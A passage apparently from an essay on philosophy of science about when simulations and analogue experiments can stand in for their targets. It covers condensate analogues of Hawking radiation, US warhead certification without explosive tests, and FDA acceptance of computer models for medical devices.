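Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, set the two descriptions side by side. The equation for small sound waves in a moving fluid contains the term

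c² − v²

where c is the speed of sound and v the speed of the fluid. The equation for a wave near a black hole of mass M has a matching term,

c² − 2GM/r

where c is now the speed of light, G is Newton's gravitational constant and r is the distance from the centre. The terms correspond if the fluid moves at √(2GM/r), which is the speed that an object falling from far away would reach at that distance. Sound is trapped where the fluid moves faster than sound, and light is trapped where r is less than 2GM/c², or about three kilometres for the Sun's mass. With a suitable choice of fluid and flow, the rest of the equation matches too.

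Hawking's calculation then applies to phonons, the smallest units of sound. It predicts a temperature T given by

kT = (ħ/2π) × (the rate at which v − c increases across the horizon)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A more abrupt horizon is hotter.

Steinhauer (2015), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, tested Hawking's theory of black hole radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum object. A laser created a step in the atoms' energy and swept it along the cloud. Atoms sped up as they passed over the step and then moved faster than sound, so the step acted as a horizon that sound could not cross back over. In Hawking's theory, radiation comes in pairs, with one particle escaping and its partner falling in. Across 4,600 runs, density fluctuations on the two sides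 of the horizon were correlated as the theory predicts. Assuming that phonons (quanta of sound) of different frequencies are uncorrelated, the high-energy pairs were entangled and the low-energy pairs were not. Nobody could make this measurement on a real black hole, because no signal comes back from the inside.

*Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) examined the published evidence and raised "severe doubts" about it. Steinhauer's group then improved the apparatus. Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, report 7,400 runs with a condensate of 8,000 rubidium atoms:

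| | Speed of flow | Speed of sound | v − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the horizon | 0.23 mm/s | 0.52 mm/s | −0.29 mm/s |
| Inside the horizon | 0.90 mm/s | 0.31 mm/s | +0.59 mm/s |

They predicted a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree from the shape of the cloud. According to the formula, this corresponds to a rise in v − c of about 0.29 mm/s per micrometre at the horizon. At that rate, the whole change in the table would occur within about three micrometres. The measured correlations fitted a thermal spectrum at the predicted temperature, with no adjustable parameters. This is better evidence than the first experiment's, because a spurious signal would be unlikely to have both the right strength and the right spectrum.

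### What the condensate shows about black holes

The condensate emits real phonons. Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that this could be evidence about black holes.

Their argument concerns a weak point in Hawking's calculation, which traces the radiation back to waves near the horizon with wavelengths so short that known physics may not apply to them. Fluids have a similar problem, because the equations for sound fail at very short distances, where a fluid is no longer continuous. If the radiation still appears in several media with different microscopic structures, the effect seems to be *universal*, meaning that it doesn't depend on microscopic details. Theoretical calculations suggest the same could be true of black holes. Dardashti and colleagues conclude that experiments on a variety of fluids could confirm that black holes radiate.

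*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), which the three wrote with Stephan Hartmann, expresses the argument in probabilities. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the claim that the effect is universal (X) has a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose also that the claim that Hawking's model correctly describes black holes (M) has a probability of 80 per cent if X is true and 20 per cent if X is false. M then starts at 50 per cent. If a successful experiment is 1.64 times as likely when X is true as when it is false, one success raises X to 62 per cent and M to 57 per cent. Ten successes in different media, if each counts as independent evidence, raise X above 99 per cent but leave M just under 80 per cent.

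Further successes, however many, could not raise M above 80 per cent. Because of this *saturation*, the four conclude that even an extraordinarily wide range of fluids would not conclusively confirm Hawking radiation in black holes. Thébault had been more hopeful in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), which suggests that a condensate can "stand in" for an astrophysical black hole.

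Crowther and colleagues think the argument is circular. One premise is that Hawking's model is adequate for black holes, but anyone who accepts this has already accepted that black holes radiate. Nobody has tested the model on a black hole, and no confirmed theory of quantum gravity supports it. In the example, the probability of M rises only because M was assumed to be more likely if X is true. If M were 50 per cent likely whether or not X is true, its probability would still be 50 per cent after ten experiments. Crowther and colleagues add that the best-known calculations of universality assume a preferred frame of reference at tiny scales, which ordinary experiments have made unlikely.

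The objection holds if the doubt is whether the model fits black holes at all. It is weaker if the only worry is the very short wavelengths, since the condensate shows that the effect can survive a similar problem. But the first doubt is more serious, and experiments on fluids can't remove it.

This case also counts against Guala's criterion. A pendulum and an electrical circuit are made of very different materials, yet physicists can use the circuit to study resonance in pendulums because they have tested pendulums too. Crowther and colleagues therefore define an analogue experiment as one whose target is inaccessible, whatever the experiment is made of. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026), a physics thesis, argues that such experiments can be useful without confirming anything, and uses them in its account of how an expanding universe produces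 particles.

### Certifying warheads without exploding them

American weapons designers could once observe the nuclear explosions they now simulate. By the official count, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. Since then, its laboratories have judged the condition of ageing warheads from computer models, records of old tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

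In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. This first stage, the *primary*, sets off a *secondary* that releases most of the energy. If the primary is too weak, the secondary fails. The laboratories therefore compare the *margin*, which is the gap between the primary's expected energy and the minimum the secondary needs, with the *uncertainty*, which is how far the expected figure could be wrong.

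The real figures are secret, but suppose the secondary needs 5 units of energy and the models predict 8, give or take 1.5. The margin is 3, which is twice the uncertainty. If ageing lowers the prediction to 7 and a replacement part raises the uncertainty to 2, the margin falls to 2 and only equals the uncertainty. The laboratories could then make the primary stronger or do experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

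Each kind of experiment reproduces part of what happens in a warhead:

| Experiment | What it shares with a warhead | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical test in a tunnel in Nevada | Plutonium under pressure from explosives | A self-sustaining chain reaction |
| X-ray images of a mock primary imploding | The shape and the explosives | Plutonium in the shell |
| Laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility | Fusion at extreme temperature and pressure | A warhead's size and design |
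| Flight test | The casing, electronics and delivery system | A working nuclear explosive |

Technicians also take some warheads out of the stockpile every year and dismantle them to look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age.

Guala would regard the subcritical tests as experiments, since they use the same metal as the weapon. The laboratories need them because theory alone doesn't predict accurately enough how plutonium behaves when it is crushed, or how decades of its own radioactivity change it. But no experiment on the list shows that all the stages work together. The laboratories rely on computer models for that, and check the models against the old explosions. Every change to a warhead takes it further from the designs that those explosions tested, so the laboratories try to keep refurbished and new warheads close to those designs. If the models and people's interpretation of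 the old data share an error, it could still go unnoticed, as with a training simulator for a reactor that nobody has built.

Every year the directors of the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, must report whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether an explosive test is necessary. The commander of the US nuclear forces makes a separate assessment. The directors have repeatedly reported that no test was needed.

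The decision not to test is largely a matter of policy. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. A 1992 law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and several have since. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly carrying out an explosive test in 2020, which China denied. These disputes were about deterrence and what other countries were doing, and did not arise because the laboratories had found a technical question that only an explosion could answer.

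### Computer models as medical evidence

Medical regulators can usually compare a model with real devices and patients, so they can be more explicit about how good it has to be. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard, ASME V&V 40, for judging computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in guidance it completed in November 2023.

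Suppose a company wants to know whether a new hip implant will crack after years of walking. Under the standard, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. State the *question of interest*: will any size of the implant crack under a given load within ten million steps?
2. State the *context of use*, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence there will be. The company might use the model to find the weakest size and then test that size in a machine, or it might use the model instead of the machine.
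3. Assess the *model risk*, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Replacing the machine carries more risk than choosing which size to put in it.
4. Set goals for the model's credibility in proportion to that risk.
5. Gather the evidence, and decide whether it is good enough for this use.

The evidence comes from *verification*, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which checks its results against reality. The company must also show that the validation applies to the intended use. A model that accurately predicts how a large implant bends may fail to predict how a small one cracks. Winsberg warns that verification and validation are hard to separate in practice, because programmers sometimes choose equations whose errors cancel those of the method used to solve them. The program may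 then match the test data only because the two errors cancel, and its results will be wrong under conditions where they don't.

The FDA has authorised a model that estimates whether a narrowed artery is keeping the heart from getting enough blood. Doctors usually test for this by threading a wire into the artery and measuring the pressure on both sides of the narrowing while the blood is flowing as fast as possible. If the pressure beyond the narrowing is 80 per cent or less of the pressure before it, the narrowing is probably serious. The model, made by the company HeartFlow, instead takes the shape of the arteries from a CT scan, estimates the resistance of the vessels that are too small to see, and calculates the pressures from the equations of fluid flow. The calculation doesn't need to produce a physical flow of blood, because the doctor needs only the ratio of the two pressures.

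In a trial published in 2014, called NXT, 254 patients had both the scan and the wire. The wire found a serious narrowing in 80 of them. The model identified 86 per cent of these patients and correctly cleared 79 per cent of the others:

| | Model finds a problem | Model finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Wire finds a problem | 69 patients | 11 patients |
| Wire finds none | 37 patients | 137 patients |

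About a third of the patients whom the model flagged did not have the problem. But doctors who judged the scans by eye cleared only 34 per cent of the healthy patients, though they caught 94 per cent of those with the problem. The FDA authorised the model in November 2014 for stable patients, as evidence to be weighed with symptoms and other tests. This restriction makes the error rate easier to accept. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary procedure with the wire, and a doctor who still suspects a blockage can order that procedure even if the model finds none.

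The FDA also agreed in 2008 that developers of automatic insulin pumps could test their control programs on 300 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes instead of on animals. The programs still had to go through trials in people before the pumps could go on sale.

Drug regulators are also moving toward accepting substitutes for animal tests. In 2022 Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals before trying them in people. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing within three to five years. It would start with monoclonal antibodies, proteins designed to attach to a particular target in the body. The replacements include computer models, human cells and miniature organs grown in the laboratory. In December 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten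 or skip six-month studies in monkeys.

The 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412 shows why regulators no longer treat a living animal as automatically the better evidence. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as large as the one six volunteers received in London. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Researchers later found that certain human immune cells carry the antibody's target, while the corresponding cells in those monkeys don't. A monkey shares far more material with a person than a computer or a dish of cells does, but it lacked the one similarity that mattered here, which supports Parker's view. The case doesn't show that a computer model would have done better, since a programmer who didn't know about the difference would have left it out. Human cells in a dish can reveal such a difference even if nobody has thought of it, which is the advantage Morgan claims for experiments.

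### The conditions for accepting a substitute

Weapons laboratories and medical regulators judge simulations by much the same rule. They start with a specific question, such as whether a weapon's primary will ignite its secondary, and identify the quantities the model must get right. They test those quantities against the real system as far as they can, and allow less error where a mistake would do more harm. Reactor regulators similarly compare a simulator with its plant at the control panel, and NIST tests a cipher's outputs separately from the security of the device.

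None of these bodies requires the model to share the target's material or internal organisation as such. But a model that matches a system's internal workings is more likely to be right in untested conditions, such as a new size of implant, than one that only fits past results.

People applying the rule can still reach a provisional answer when the tests are incomplete, by asking for a larger margin or restricting how others use the model. They can't reach one if there have been no tests against the target. The condensate meets the other conditions unusually well, because the question is precise and the measured temperature agrees with the prediction. Crowther and colleagues accept that its status could change. If astronomers detected Hawking radiation from a black hole and confirmed the relevant parts of the model, physicists could use condensates to learn about black holes in the ordinary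 way, even though the atoms would be unchanged.
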